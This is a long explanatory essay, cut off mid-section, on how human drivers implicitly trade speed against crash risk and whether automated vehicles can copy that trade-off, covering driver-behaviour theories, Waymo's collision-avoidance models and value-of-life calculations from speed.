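# How people trade speed against risk in everyday decisions, and whether machines can learn to do the same

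## What it means to trade speed against risk without deciding to

A driver on a highway keeps a little above the speed limit and rather close to the car in front. This shortens the trip by a few minutes and slightly raises the chance of a crash. The driver has given up some safety to save time, but would probably deny having weighed one against the other, and may well be right. An implicit trade-off is a choice of this sort, in which someone gives up some of one good for another without consciously comparing them. People make such choices all day and rarely need to spell them out, but engineers who build self-driving cars do, because a program that picks a speed has to base it on something, whether a formula that somebody wrote or recordings of how people drive.

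Cost-benefit analysis is the explicit version of the same exercise. A road authority that sets a speed limit this way estimates the hours each candidate limit would save and the deaths it would add, converts both into money, and picks the limit with the best balance. Critics can attack the figures because they are written down. The highway driver also trades time against the risk of death, and the choice implies a price for a life, but nobody has written that price down and the driver could not state it.

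### Why nobody can decline the trade

Even a very careful person or machine cannot avoid trading safety for time. A philosopher who worked with engineers at Stanford's Center for Automotive Research explained why in an article for general readers in The Conversation. A car moving faster than walking pace cannot avoid hitting a child who runs into the road at the last second. Walking pace is too slow for people who need to get places, so driving at any speed they would actually use carries some chance of killing somebody. Someone who stays at home and never drives has also made a trade, giving up speed for safety.

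The point holds for a machine even in a decision as small as whether to brake, which *Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) uses as an example. The car's sensors detect something on the road that could be a pedestrian or a bag. The software scores how likely it is to be a pedestrian and brakes when the score passes a threshold. With a low threshold the car keeps stopping for bags, and with a high one it will eventually fail to stop for a person. No threshold removes both kinds of error as long as the sensors are imperfect, so whoever sets one also decides how many needless stops to accept to avoid missing one pedestrian, whether or not they thought of it that way.

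The pattern is just as common outside driving. A pedestrian crosses against a red light to save half a minute. A commuter leaves home at the last possible moment for a train, risking nothing worse than a missed connection. But people don't always favour speed. *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, a 2020 paper on robots that work alongside people, asked survey participants whether they would stop at a light that might turn red or accelerate through it. They tended to stop even when the light rarely turned red and accelerating was the better choice under the study's scoring.

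These people make small decisions under uncertainty, whereas the dilemmas philosophers like to discuss involve one terrible choice with known consequences. *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) describes ordinary life as a long sequence of such small decisions, in which people constantly trade off values. A driver's accepted risk also builds up through thousands of small pedal adjustments.

### Satisficing and revealed preference

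One explanation of how people trade speed against risk without comparing the two is satisficing, an idea introduced by the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. To satisfice is to take the first option that is good enough, without looking for the best one. *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of “satisficing” (1933‐1947)* (Brown, 2004) traces the idea to Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*, in which Simon set out to adjust an economic theory that treated choice as maximising. Simon doubted "economic man", whom he describes in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* as someone who knows nearly everything relevant about his surroundings, has a stable system of preferences, and can compute which course of action ranks highest on it.

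A highway driver probably speeds up until the pace feels all right, then holds it and reconsiders only when rain starts or a lorry pulls in ahead. This is satisficing, or settling for what is good enough instead of searching for the best option. The driver still trades speed against risk through the threshold for what counts as good enough. Someone who finds a shorter gap acceptable gets through traffic sooner but has less room to brake.

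Asking drivers where their threshold lies is unlikely to tell an observer much. Economists have another method, revealed preference, which means inferring a person's values from their choices. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preferences as choices, without reference to mental states, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy economists have largely not followed him. On his definition, a highway driver has a preference between saving time and avoiding crashes simply by driving at a certain speed. If choices are only evidence about something in the mind, the driver may have no such preference, and the number an observer computes describes the driving in a way the driver might not recognise or endorse.

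### Weights, reward functions and policies

*Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2023) describes a driver who wants to turn right while another car approaches and speeds up. On a scale from −1 to 1, waiting scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress, while turning scores −0.9 for safety and 1 for progress. Comparing the two actions requires a weight for each goal, a number that sets how much that goal counts relative to the other. If safety and progress each get a weight of 0.5, waiting scores higher overall, at 0.3 to 0.05. If the weight on safety falls to 0.2 and the weight on progress rises to 0.8, turning scores higher, at 0.62 to 0.18.

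The formula that adds up these weighted scores is called a reward function. A machine that uses one picks the action with the highest expected score, which is the average over everything that might happen next, weighted by likelihood. A cost function adds up weighted penalties instead, and the machine picks the action with the lowest total. (Machine learning researchers mostly talk about rewards, and control engineers about costs.) A policy is the rule, written or learned, that a machine uses to turn what it senses into an action, such as "turn if the approaching car is more than five seconds away". Safety and progress need not appear in a policy, even if somebody used a reward function to arrive at it. Published reward functions for driving are longer than the one at the junction but similar in kind. The one in *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) has separate scores for safety, progress,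 comfort and traffic rules, each between zero and one, with heavier weights on the goals its designers rank higher.

Revealed preference reverses the calculation, inferring the weights from the choice. If the driver at the junction waits, the observer learns only that the weight on safety is at least about 0.39, because waiting beats turning only above that value. A satisficing driver might also have waited. Sarkar and colleagues model satisficing with a safety threshold. The driver judges an option by its progress if its safety clears the threshold, and by its safety alone if it does not. Under this model, the wait shows only that the threshold is no lower than −0.9, because with a lower threshold turning would have counted as safe enough and won on progress.

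Researchers tested two models, one based on weights and the other on thresholds, on drone recordings of about 4,400 encounters at an intersection, a roundabout and a crosswalk. Some set of weights could justify each choice, but this is weak evidence for the weight model, because when one option is safer and the other is quicker, there is always a weight that justifies either. The threshold model was easier to refute. The version in which drivers respond to what the others do could account for 68% of the choices at the intersection, nearly all of those at the roundabout and all of those at the crosswalk. In predicting choices the models had not seen, weights did better at the intersection and the roundabout, while thresholds did better at the crosswalk, where drivers are more cautious.

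The inferred weights cluster near the extremes, as if drivers mostly cared about safety alone or progress alone. At least part of this clustering comes from the method, which picks the weights that make a choice score highest from all those that fit it. For the driver who waited, that gives a safety weight of 1, even though 0.4 would fit just as well.

Speed is a continuous choice, but the same reasoning works at the margin. Suppose that driving one kilometre per hour faster would raise the chance of a crash on a trip by one in a million and lower the chance of arriving late by one in a thousand. A driver who has chosen the current speed optimally must then count a crash as a thousand times worse than being late. Bontempi applies this reasoning to ten speed rules for a simulated car that has four hours to cover 250 kilometres. The aggressive rules imply that arriving late is very bad, and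 the cautious ones imply that a little more crash risk is worth taking only for a very large gain in punctuality. These inferences hold only if the chosen speed is optimal. A satisficer settles for the first speed that feels acceptable, so the ratio at that speed may not reflect the driver's priorities.

A reward function fixes how much crash risk a machine will accept, even if its designer hoped to rule crashes out. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) tests for this level of risk by comparing a car that stays parked with one that sets out and either arrives or crashes. Suppose arriving scores 1, staying parked 0 and crashing −999. Setting out is then the better action as long as fewer than one trip in a thousand ends in a crash. A larger penalty lowers the accepted risk, but only an infinite penalty brings it to zero, and a car with an infinite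 penalty would never leave its parking space. People seem to have a limit too, since they sometimes refuse to drive in severe weather, as Knox and colleagues point out.

### Three meanings of "the same trade-off"

The claim that a machine makes the same trade-off as people could mean three things, and the rest of the text tests all three. The machine might behave as people do, with similar speeds and gaps in similar traffic. It might give a minute the same weight relative to a crash as a person does. Or it might change that weight when circumstances give a reason to, as a driver does when a passenger urgently needs a hospital.

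A machine can perform about as well as an expert without learning how the expert weighs speed against risk. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng note that it is hard to write down exactly how the goals of driving should trade off, so they have a machine learn from an expert's example instead. Their algorithm produces a policy that performs about as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own reward function, but may never recover that function.

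A change of place can also alter the trade-off between speed and risk, even if the driving stays the same. Bontempi imagines a car that learned to drive over millions of kilometres of Arizona desert, where collisions are unlikely, and now has an owner in the middle of Naples. If the owner accepts the car driving there exactly as it did in Arizona, the owner is putting a lower weight on human life than the designers intended. To keep the designers' weights, the car would have to drive differently.

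Slowing down for Naples would not be the third thing, because the danger has changed but the weights have not. When a passenger needs a hospital, the weights do change, because each minute matters more. In principle, fixed weights seem to be enough if the reward function includes urgency and everything else that could matter. Knox and colleagues suggest something similar: the machine could observe context, such as the region and its driving culture, and a single reward function could cover every case. In practice, somebody has to write that function, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that even a plain reward function for driving would need an exhaustive list of behaviours and a weight for each.

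It is also unclear whether people change their weights. In the drone recordings, the safety weights that Sarkar and colleagues inferred differed significantly between slower and faster vehicles in 72% of comparisons, and in those comparisons higher speed went with a lower weight on safety. The thresholds differed significantly in 42% of comparisons. Drivers may change their weights as the situation changes, or they may keep a fairly steady threshold, with the inferred weights varying because drivers were never using weights.

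Researchers at Delft University of Technology study the third sense. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) look at routine scenes, such as an empty intersection, where legality and comfort can conflict and a rigid rule works badly. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) argues that human drivers often know what to do in such scenes because they read the context, and that automated cars should likewise respond to the reasons people would give.

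*CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026), the group's most direct test, examines vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. The model decides whether an automated car should overtake a cyclist on a narrow road with double solid yellow lines or stay behind. The experimenters compared its decisions with and without human reasons stated in the instructions, and varied the time to a collision with oncoming traffic, the presence of a car behind and the time already spent waiting. Stating the reasons moved the decisions towards what experts recommended, though the model was more sensitive to some circumstances than to others. The experimenters supplied the reasons, so it remains unclear whether such a model would act on a reason that nobody had mentioned to it.

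## How drivers choose a speed and a gap

Since the 1930s, psychologists have offered competing explanations of how drivers settle on a speed and a gap, such as 70 miles per hour and two seconds behind a lorry. They mostly agree that drivers keep something within bounds and change speed when it drifts, but they disagree about what it is. Whether a machine can learn to trade time against crash risk as drivers do depends on which explanation is right, because in several of them drivers never compare the two.

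### What drivers might be holding steady

In *A Theoretical Field-Analysis of Automobile-Driving* (1938), the American psychologists James Gibson and Laurence Crooks proposed that a driver sees a field of safe travel, which consists of all the paths the car could take at that moment without hitting anything. The field is roughly tongue-shaped, reaching far ahead on an empty road and shrinking when a lorry pulls in or a bend hides the view. The minimum stopping zone, the stretch the car would still cover under full braking, lies inside the field and grows with speed. The driver steers along the middle of the field and slows down when its far edge comes too near the stopping zone, so choosing a speed also means choosing a gap. Gibson and Crooks based their argument on familiar manoeuvres such as overtaking, not on measurements of drivers. They gave no way to compute the field, so their theory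 predicts that a driver will slow for a blind corner but not by how much.

Skin briefly conducts electricity better when a person is startled or tense. In 1964 the British researcher D. H. Taylor counted these responses in people driving on very different kinds of road. The responses came at about the same rate per minute everywhere, because people drove more slowly where the road made them tense. Taylor concluded that drivers adjust their speed to keep tension at a level they are willing to tolerate. But physical effort and anything that demands attention also cause skin responses, so a constant rate might only show that drivers handle events at a steady rate.

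In 1982, Gerald Wilde, a professor at Queen's University in Canada, described risk-taking as working like a thermostat. In his theory, risk homeostasis, each person has a target level of risk. Drivers who perceive less risk than their target drive faster or follow more closely, and those who perceive more take greater care. The target depends on the benefits and drawbacks of risky behaviour (time saved, speeding tickets) and of safe behaviour (insurance discounts, time lost). A safety measure that doesn't change these incentives should therefore lower the crash rate only temporarily.

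Wilde's favourite evidence came from Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Traffic deaths dropped sharply and took between eighteen months and two years to return to their earlier trend. Insurance claims fell by 40% and were back to normal about six weeks later. Wilde thought that drivers saw the roads as more dangerous, took more care, and relaxed as they got used to the change. But the same pattern would appear if drivers had no target level of risk and were careful only while the change was new. A bigger problem for his theory is that American road deaths per head fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012, mostly because of vehicle safety standards. If drivers adjusted their behaviour to keep risk at a target level, they would have cancelled out this fall, unless the target fell too. Nobody can measure the target independently, so a defender of the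 theory can always say that it did.

In the 1970s, the Finnish psychologists Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala based their zero-risk theory on the observation that drivers normally feel no risk. According to the theory, motives such as hurry make drivers go faster, and fear slows them only when a safety margin becomes smaller than they are used to. The margin may be the distance to the edge of the road, or the time headway, which is the time the car needs to reach the present position of the car in front. Each uneventful trip weakens the fear a little, until the margin becomes a habit and the driver stops noticing it.

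*That's close enough* (2010), a simulator experiment by Lewis-Evans, de Waard and Brookhuis, later provided good evidence for this. Participants followed a car at headways between half a second and four seconds and rated how risky, difficult and comfortable each one felt. Their ratings barely changed across the longer headways and worsened once the gap fell to roughly two seconds. Drivers who monitored risk all the time should have reported it rising steadily as the gap shrank. The main objection to the theory is that it doesn't explain much about where a particular margin comes from. It is also hard to rule out that drivers track low levels of risk without being aware of it, since they would give the same ratings.

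The Irish psychologist Ray Fuller proposed that drivers regulate how difficult the task is. He argued that difficulty depends on the difference between what the road demands and what the driver can manage at that moment, and that drivers can adjust it most easily by changing speed. This explains why a tired driver slows down on a road that has not changed. In 2008, Fuller and colleagues showed people films of the same roads at increasing speeds. Ratings of difficulty rose with speed, while estimates of the chance of a crash stayed near zero until the speed was high. But ratings of how risky the drive felt rose almost exactly in step with difficulty, so the experiment could not show which of the two a driver regulates. In the headway experiment, difficulty stayed flat until the gap became short, which is also evidence against a steady rise.

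### How much safety drivers give back

Gibson and Crooks predicted that better brakes would lead drivers to go faster or follow more closely. Better brakes shorten the stopping zone, so a driver who keeps the same proportion between zone and field will drive faster or leave a smaller gap. Others tested this prediction with anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so that the driver can still steer.

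Researchers spent three years following a Munich taxi fleet in which some cabs had anti-lock brakes and the others were identical except for lacking them. The crash rates were about the same, or slightly higher for the cabs with anti-lock brakes. In studies in Canada, Denmark and Germany, drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster, followed more closely and braked later. Crash statistics are more mixed. A 2004 analysis linked anti-lock brakes to an 18% lower risk of crashes between vehicles and a 35% higher risk of running off the road. In 2010, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that motorcycle models with anti-lock brakes were 37% less likely to be in a fatal crash.

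Such behaviour is called risk compensation, and economists and psychologists have argued for decades about how large it is. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, claimed in 1975 that drivers had offset virtually all the benefit of American car safety regulation. A reanalysis of his data found numerous errors, and his model failed to predict death rates from before the regulation. Later studies have found risk compensation in many settings, but it generally cancels less than half of the benefit a safety measure would have if people didn't change their behaviour.

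Seat belts help to test the theories against each other. A belt makes a crash less deadly, so Wilde's theory predicts that drivers will speed up after putting one on. It doesn't shorten stopping distance, so a driver who keeps safety margins has no reason to change. When Newfoundland enforced a belt law, belt use rose from 16% to 77%. Researchers compared speed, following distance, turns in front of oncoming traffic and stopping at amber lights with the same behaviours in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Driving changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that Newfoundland's drivers became slower on expressways. A 2003 study across the United States also found no significant effect of belt use on driving.

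Some evidence supports Wilde's theory that drivers aim for a target level of risk. A 1994 study found that people drove faster and less carefully when wearing seat belts. In a simulator experiment from the same year, higher speed limits and smaller fines made people drive faster without changing how often they crashed. Still, drivers seem to compensate most for changes they can feel through the pedals, which fits a theory based on safety margins better than it fits Wilde's.

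### Accepting a gap

Drivers develop their safety margins over years, but a driver waiting to turn across oncoming traffic has only a second or two to decide. Psychologists model such quick choices as evidence accumulation. The driver gets a series of noisy impressions of the next car's distance and speed, and each one moves a running total towards "go" or "wait". When the total reaches the threshold for either option, the driver chooses it.

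In the simplest version, the total drifts towards the correct answer at an average rate *v*, with random noise of size *s*, and stops at a distance *a* from the start. The average decision time is (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*/*s*²), and the chance of a wrong choice is 1/(1 + e^(2*av*/*s*²)). If *v*, *s* and *a* are all 1, a decision takes 0.76 time units on average and is wrong 12% of the time. Halving *a* cuts the average time to 0.23 units and raises the error rate to 27%. In traffic, the wrong choice is either refusing a safe gap or taking one that is too short.

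In the model, time pressure lowers the threshold. When people in laboratory tasks judge, for example, which way a cloud of dots is moving, telling them to hurry makes them faster and less accurate, and a lower threshold accounts for most of the change. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2024), Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula applied the idea to left turns in a driving simulator. In their model the threshold falls as the oncoming car gets closer, so the driver needs less evidence to commit. A driver's threshold therefore also sets a small trade-off between time spent looking and the risk of a mistake, though few people would recognise it as a preference.

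### A driver who imagines what happens next

The theories about margins don't specify the calculations, and the left-turn model covers a single choice between two actions. Researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, have tried to cover more of driving with one mechanism. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023) argues that earlier psychological work was either not computational enough or limited to particular scenarios. It models routine driving, including how people trade progress against caution when passing something that blocks their view. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Delft University of Technology and Waymo, extends that model to emergencies.

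Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, holds that a living thing acts to keep meeting the observations it expects and prefers, as a fish expects and prefers to be in water. A driver expects to make progress, stay in lane and not collide. A simulated driver in Schumann and colleagues' program repeats the following steps many times every second or two during a conflict.

The simulated driver first estimates the position and speed of the car ahead from the angle that car takes up in its view and the rate at which the angle grows, which researchers call looming. It cannot detect looming below a certain rate. It stores the estimate as a set of samples, each one a possible state of the world. The more widely the samples are scattered, the less certain the estimate.

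The program then simulates each sample forward using simple vehicle physics and some random noise, which yields many possible futures for the other car. Schumann and colleagues bias the samples towards futures in which the other car obeys the norms of the road, such as keeping its lane or giving way. Without this bias, the modelled driver would be overly cautious, since any car in the next lane could physically swerve. The bias weakens once the other car starts breaking the norms.

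Next the simulated driver checks its current plan against these futures. The further the expected observations fall short of the preferred ones, the greater the surprise. A later extension of the model, *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026), writes the rule as E_t = E_(t−1) + λε_t, where the accumulated surprise E grows at each step by the new surprise ε, scaled by a constant λ. While E is below a threshold, the driver keeps the old plan and extends it by one step. When E reaches the threshold, the driver drops the plan and looks for a new one. Evidence accumulation therefore determines when the driver reconsiders, while a separate step determines what it does. Schumann and colleagues kept the threshold fixed, so their simulations don't include a hurried driver with a lower threshold. An urgent scene brings a faster response because surprise builds up faster.

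To find a new plan, the program samples a limited number of candidate sequences of braking and steering, then samples more sequences similar to the promising ones. It picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy, a score with two parts. One part favors plans that keep the desired speed, stay in lane, avoid harsh braking or steering, avoid or soften a collision, and leave enough room that no collision becomes unavoidable. The other part favors plans that would reduce uncertainty, such as moving to see past a parked van. The driver carries out the plan's first action, and the cycle repeats.

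In one simulation, the driver's reaction time has three parts. Two cars travel at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds apart, and the front one brakes hard. The simulated driver takes 0.6 seconds to see that the car ahead is slowing. Surprise takes another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold, and moving a foot from one pedal to the other takes 0.2 seconds, so the driver starts braking 1.4 seconds after the front car does. At 25 metres per second with a one-second gap, braking alone may not be enough, and the simulated driver also steers around the other car.

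### How well the model fits

Schumann and colleagues tested the model on three kinds of conflict. In one, the car ahead brakes. They compared 896 simulations of this conflict with a meta-analysis of human braking times and with records of how hard people brake in real driving in the United States and Africa. Like people, the simulated drivers reacted faster when the gap was shorter and braked harder when a collision was closer. In another conflict, an oncoming car veers across the road. They compared the model's behavior with a University of Leeds simulator study, which had 21 or 22 human drives for each of three angles of approach. Most participants avoided the car at the steep and shallow angles, but a majority hit it at the middle angle, where they could not tell which way would be clear. The simulated drivers crashed in 82% of runs at the middle angle and only rarely at the shallow one.

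The third conflict provides the most persuasive evidence because the researchers had not adjusted the model to it. In a Canadian simulator study, a car turned right into the participant's lane without giving way. Typical reaction times for the model's simulated drivers and the human drivers differed by no more than about 0.2 seconds. Both groups usually avoided a crash when the other car pulled away from a standstill, but often crashed when it rolled through without stopping.

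Schumann and colleagues also removed parts of the model one at a time. Without evidence accumulation, the simulated drivers responded far faster than people and avoided every crash with the rolling car. Without the assumption that others obey the rules, they avoided nearly all of those crashes. But the fast responders braked to a stop in front of the shallow oncoming car and could no longer steer clear, and the distrustful drivers were unrealistically timid in ordinary traffic. Trusting other people to give way saves time every day and occasionally causes a crash, so it is also an implicit trade-off, though drivers probably see it as normal driving.

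The model has considerable limits. The researchers tuned it by hand, and the simulated driver assumes that nobody reacts to what it does. Its reaction times vary less than those of real people. About a tenth of the human participants hit the rolling car without visibly reacting, perhaps because they were distracted, and the model does not include distraction. In the shallow approach, it steers at least half a second later than people typically did. Its looming measure applies to objects straight ahead, so it would need additional variables for a pedestrian stepping into the street. Removing the reward for gathering information made almost no difference in these three conflicts, and Schumann and colleagues concede that without it their model resembles an established engineering method for planning under uncertainty. This suggests that the close fit comes more from the perceptual limits and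 the surprise threshold than from active inference as such.

### Waymo's Reference Driver and the Santa Monica collision

Waymo calls its version of the model the Reference Driver and uses it to assess how well its automated cars avoid crashes. Engineers can place the simulated human in a reconstructed conflict and check whether the automated car does at least as well. Since the process needs no hand-written rules or human labelling, Waymo says it could run on thousands of scenarios. The company describes the Reference Driver as "careful and competent", which is also a legal standard, discussed later with the dispute over Tesla. That description doesn't fit well with the published tests, in which the model scores better if it crashes where ordinary participants crashed. A benchmark of that kind can show that a car handles an emergency better than typical people do, which is a lower standard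 than "careful and competent".

An older Waymo model sets a stricter standard for the human driver. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) introduced NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. It models the response time and evasive manoeuvre of someone who is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) applied it to reconstructed fatal collisions. In a blog post about that work, Waymo concedes that no such human driver exists and explains that NIEON starts from whatever the automated car was doing before the conflict began, so the comparison covers only the response.

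*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. At about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car was driving at 17 mph past a queue of vehicles near an elementary school. A nine-year-old girl got out of one of the vehicles and hurried into the road from between two cars. The Waymo braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The board had not yet determined a probable cause.

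Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reported that the car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact, and that a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to "our peer-reviewed model". Waymo did not name the model, but NIEON is the most likely candidate. The Reference Driver had appeared in a preprint, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), but the journal did not accept the paper until May 2026, more than three months after the crash. Waymo's wording also fits NIEON's definition, and Philip Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, reads the comparison as one of that type. The model's identity is still unconfirmed. The road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, asked Waymo for details of every simulation relating to the incident, but the public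 copy of Waymo's reply omits the answer.

Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, objects that a careful driver would have slowed down before any child was visible, which such a comparison leaves out. NHTSA's opening notice lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and Koopman argues that a child stepping out is an ordinary event at school drop-off. He also told Axios, for *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

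Waymo's own figures allow a rough estimate of how much the approach speed matters. Suppose the car and the modelled human both start at 17 mph and brake at 7 metres per second squared. The car then hits the child at 6 mph and the human hits her at 14 mph because the human starts braking about 0.3 seconds later. If a human with the same reaction time arrived at 12 mph, and the child appeared at the same distance, the car would stop before reaching her. Nobody has shown that typical drivers pass that school at 12 mph. But if the model was NIEON in its published form, its human drove at 17 mph because the Waymo did, so the comparison doesn't test the choice of speed.

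### What there is to copy

Wilde's theory is the most convenient for an engineer who wants to copy the human trade-off. If drivers hold a target level of risk and set it by costs and benefits, then they have something like a weight for risk, and enough observation might recover it. But the evidence for a fixed target is poor. According to the margin theories, drivers keep a habitual margin, such as two seconds behind the car in front, and never compare the time saved with the risk of a crash. A value of life computed from that habit would drop whenever it rained, just as Bontempi's Arizona car put a lower weight on life once it drove in Naples. Drivers also misjudge how much time extra speed saves, which distorts the computed value further.

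Schumann and colleagues' model contains numbers that look like weights, since it scores a plan by weighing lost speed against harsh steering and collisions. These numbers may describe fairly well what a driver gives up in the last two seconds before a crash. They do not explain why the driver was going that fast, because in the braking tests the model takes the car's initial speed as the speed the driver wants. The researchers also chose the numbers by hand to make the model fit, so a good fit does not prove that people use them.

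If there is no weight to extract, an engineer can copy the driver's margin instead, but must first decide what the margin is. Suppose a driver keeps a two-second gap and needs 1.4 seconds to start braking, which leaves 0.6 seconds to spare. A machine that starts braking in 0.7 seconds could copy the two-second gap, or it could copy the 0.6 seconds to spare and follow at 1.3 seconds. Either could be a faithful copy, depending on which of the two the driver was trying to maintain. The second option uses the machine's faster reactions to follow more closely, much as the Munich taxi drivers seem to have used their better brakes to drive less cautiously.

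## The price of a life implied by a driver's speed

Drivers who keep to a habitual margin never put a price on their safety, but an observer can compute one from their speed by dividing the money or hours that driving faster saves by the deaths it adds on average. Economists call the result a value of a statistical life. In general, it is the money, or the money value of the time, that people give up for a small reduction in risk, divided by the reduction in expected deaths. Suppose 100,000 people each pay 50 euros to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 100,000. Together they pay 5 million euros and can expect one death fewer, so they value a statistical life at 5 million euros, which does not mean that any of them has agreed to die for that sum.

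### How deaths rise with speed

To calculate the price of a life implied by a driver's speed, an observer must first know how much extra speed raises the risk of death. Most estimates go back to the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson. *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model* (Nilsson, 2004) explains and tests his model, in which the number of crashes changes with the ratio of the new mean speed to the old one, raised to a power of 2 for crashes with any injury, 3 for crashes with a serious or fatal injury, and 4 for fatal crashes. Under this model, a 1% rise in mean speed increases fatal crashes by about 4%.

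Deaths rise a little faster than fatal crashes, because a crash at higher speed tends to kill more of the people in it. If *Y* is the number of fatal crashes before speeds change, *Z* the number of deaths, and *q* the ratio of new speed to old, the model predicts *q*⁴*Y* + *q*⁸(*Z* − *Y*) deaths afterwards. Most fatal crashes kill one person, so the first term dominates and the effective power is closer to 4 than to 8. When Nilsson checked the model against Swedish rural roads, it still underestimated the effect on deaths.

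Later estimates are higher. Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019), in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, pooled studies of unaltered roads where a new speed limit or stricter enforcement had changed the mean speed. Their best estimate of the power for deaths is 5.5, though it comes from only 18 results. An exponential model fitted the data about as well. It multiplies deaths by e^(0.08*d*) when mean speed rises by *d* kilometres per hour, so each extra kilometre per hour increases deaths by about 8%, whatever the starting speed.

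The choice of model matters a great deal on motorways. If traffic speeds up from 110 to 130 km/h, deaths rise 2.5-fold under the power model with an exponent of 5.5, and almost fivefold under the exponential model. Both figures are uncertain because the more robust estimates come from roads with initial speeds of 95 km/h or less. At higher speeds, the pooled results implied that slowing traffic from 125 to 95 km/h would nearly eliminate deaths, which Elvik and colleagues considered implausible. *The power model of the relationship between speed and road safety*, an earlier synthesis of 526 estimates from 115 studies, reports that the effect of speed seems to be weaker in towns than on rural roads and motorways.

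These models describe the mean speed of all traffic, whereas a driver controls the speed of one car. Three Australian studies estimated the risk for individual cars by comparing the speeds of cars that crashed with the speeds of cars that did not. Elvik and colleagues reanalysed these studies and found that a driver's own risk rose with speed in the same way as the risk of traffic as a whole, perhaps slightly less steeply. But the Australian researchers did not control for driver characteristics, so some of the extra risk may come from the kind of people who drive fast.

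### Fifty kilometres at 110 or 130

Suppose a driver has 50 km of motorway ahead and can drive at 110 or 130 km/h. For illustration, assume that the power is 4, that driving at 110 causes 2 deaths per billion kilometres, and that the driver values an hour at 15 euros.

The trip takes 27.3 minutes at 110 km/h and 23.1 minutes at 130 km/h. Driving faster saves 4.2 minutes, worth about 1.05 euros, but multiplies the risk of a death by (130/110)⁴, or 1.95. At 110 km/h the expected toll is 1 death per ten million trips, so driving at 130 km/h adds 0.95 deaths per ten million trips. Dividing 1.05 euros by that added risk gives a break-even value of about 11 million euros per life. A consistent driver who goes faster to save time values a statistical life at no more than that, while one who stays at 110 km/h values it at no less. The break-even value is the same for a trip of any length, because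 the time saved and the added risk are both proportional to distance.

Halving the value of an hour halves the implied value of a life, and so does doubling the road's death rate. For comparison, *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?* (van Benthem, 2015) gives figures for Oregon's rural interstates in the mid-1980s that work out at 5.1 fatal crashes per billion kilometres. If the faster trip burns an extra half litre of fuel at 1.60 euros a litre, that fuel costs 80 cents, so the driver accepts the added risk for a gain of 25 cents instead of 1.05 euros.

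| Change to the example | Break-even value per life |
|---|---|
| None | €11.0 million |
| Power of 5.5 instead of 4 | €7.0 million |
| Exponential model, 0.08 per km/h | €2.7 million |
| 5.1 deaths per billion km instead of 2 | €4.3 million |
| An hour worth €7.50 instead of €15 | €5.5 million |
| Half a litre of extra fuel at €1.60 a litre | €2.6 million |

Real drivers can choose any speed, so we can learn more from a driver who has settled on the best one than from someone choosing between two. At speed *v*, driving one kilometre per hour faster saves 1/*v*² hours on each kilometre. If deaths per kilometre, *r*, rise with the *n*th power of speed, it also adds *nr*/*v* deaths. With an hour worth *w*, the time saved balances the added risk when a life is worth *w*/(*nrv*). In the original example, this value is 17 million euros at 110 km/h and 7.4 million at 130. It falls because each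 further kilometre per hour saves less time and adds more risk. A driver whose best speed is 130 therefore values a life at 7.4 million euros, well under the ceiling of 11 million. As with Bontempi's simulated car, this works only if the driver has found the best speed.

### What American states accepted for 65 mph

In 1974 Congress imposed a national maximum speed limit of 55 mph to save fuel. In 1987 it allowed states to raise the limit to 65 mph, but only on rural interstates, and forty states did so immediately. The economists Orley Ashenfelter and Michael Greenstone used this change in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004) to measure what Americans would accept in exchange for a life.

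Ordinary traffic data would have misled Ashenfelter and Greenstone. Their companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), shows that speeds and deaths are almost uncorrelated on American highways, probably because people slow down when a road is dangerous. Taken at face value, this would imply that driving faster causes no deaths or, by the companion paper's method, that drivers gain almost no time for each extra death and so put a price near zero on a life. The change in the law produced a difference in speed that was unrelated to the weather or roadworks. Ashenfelter and Greenstone compared rural interstates in 21 of the states that raised the limit with similar roads in the same states and with roads in seven states that stayed at 55.

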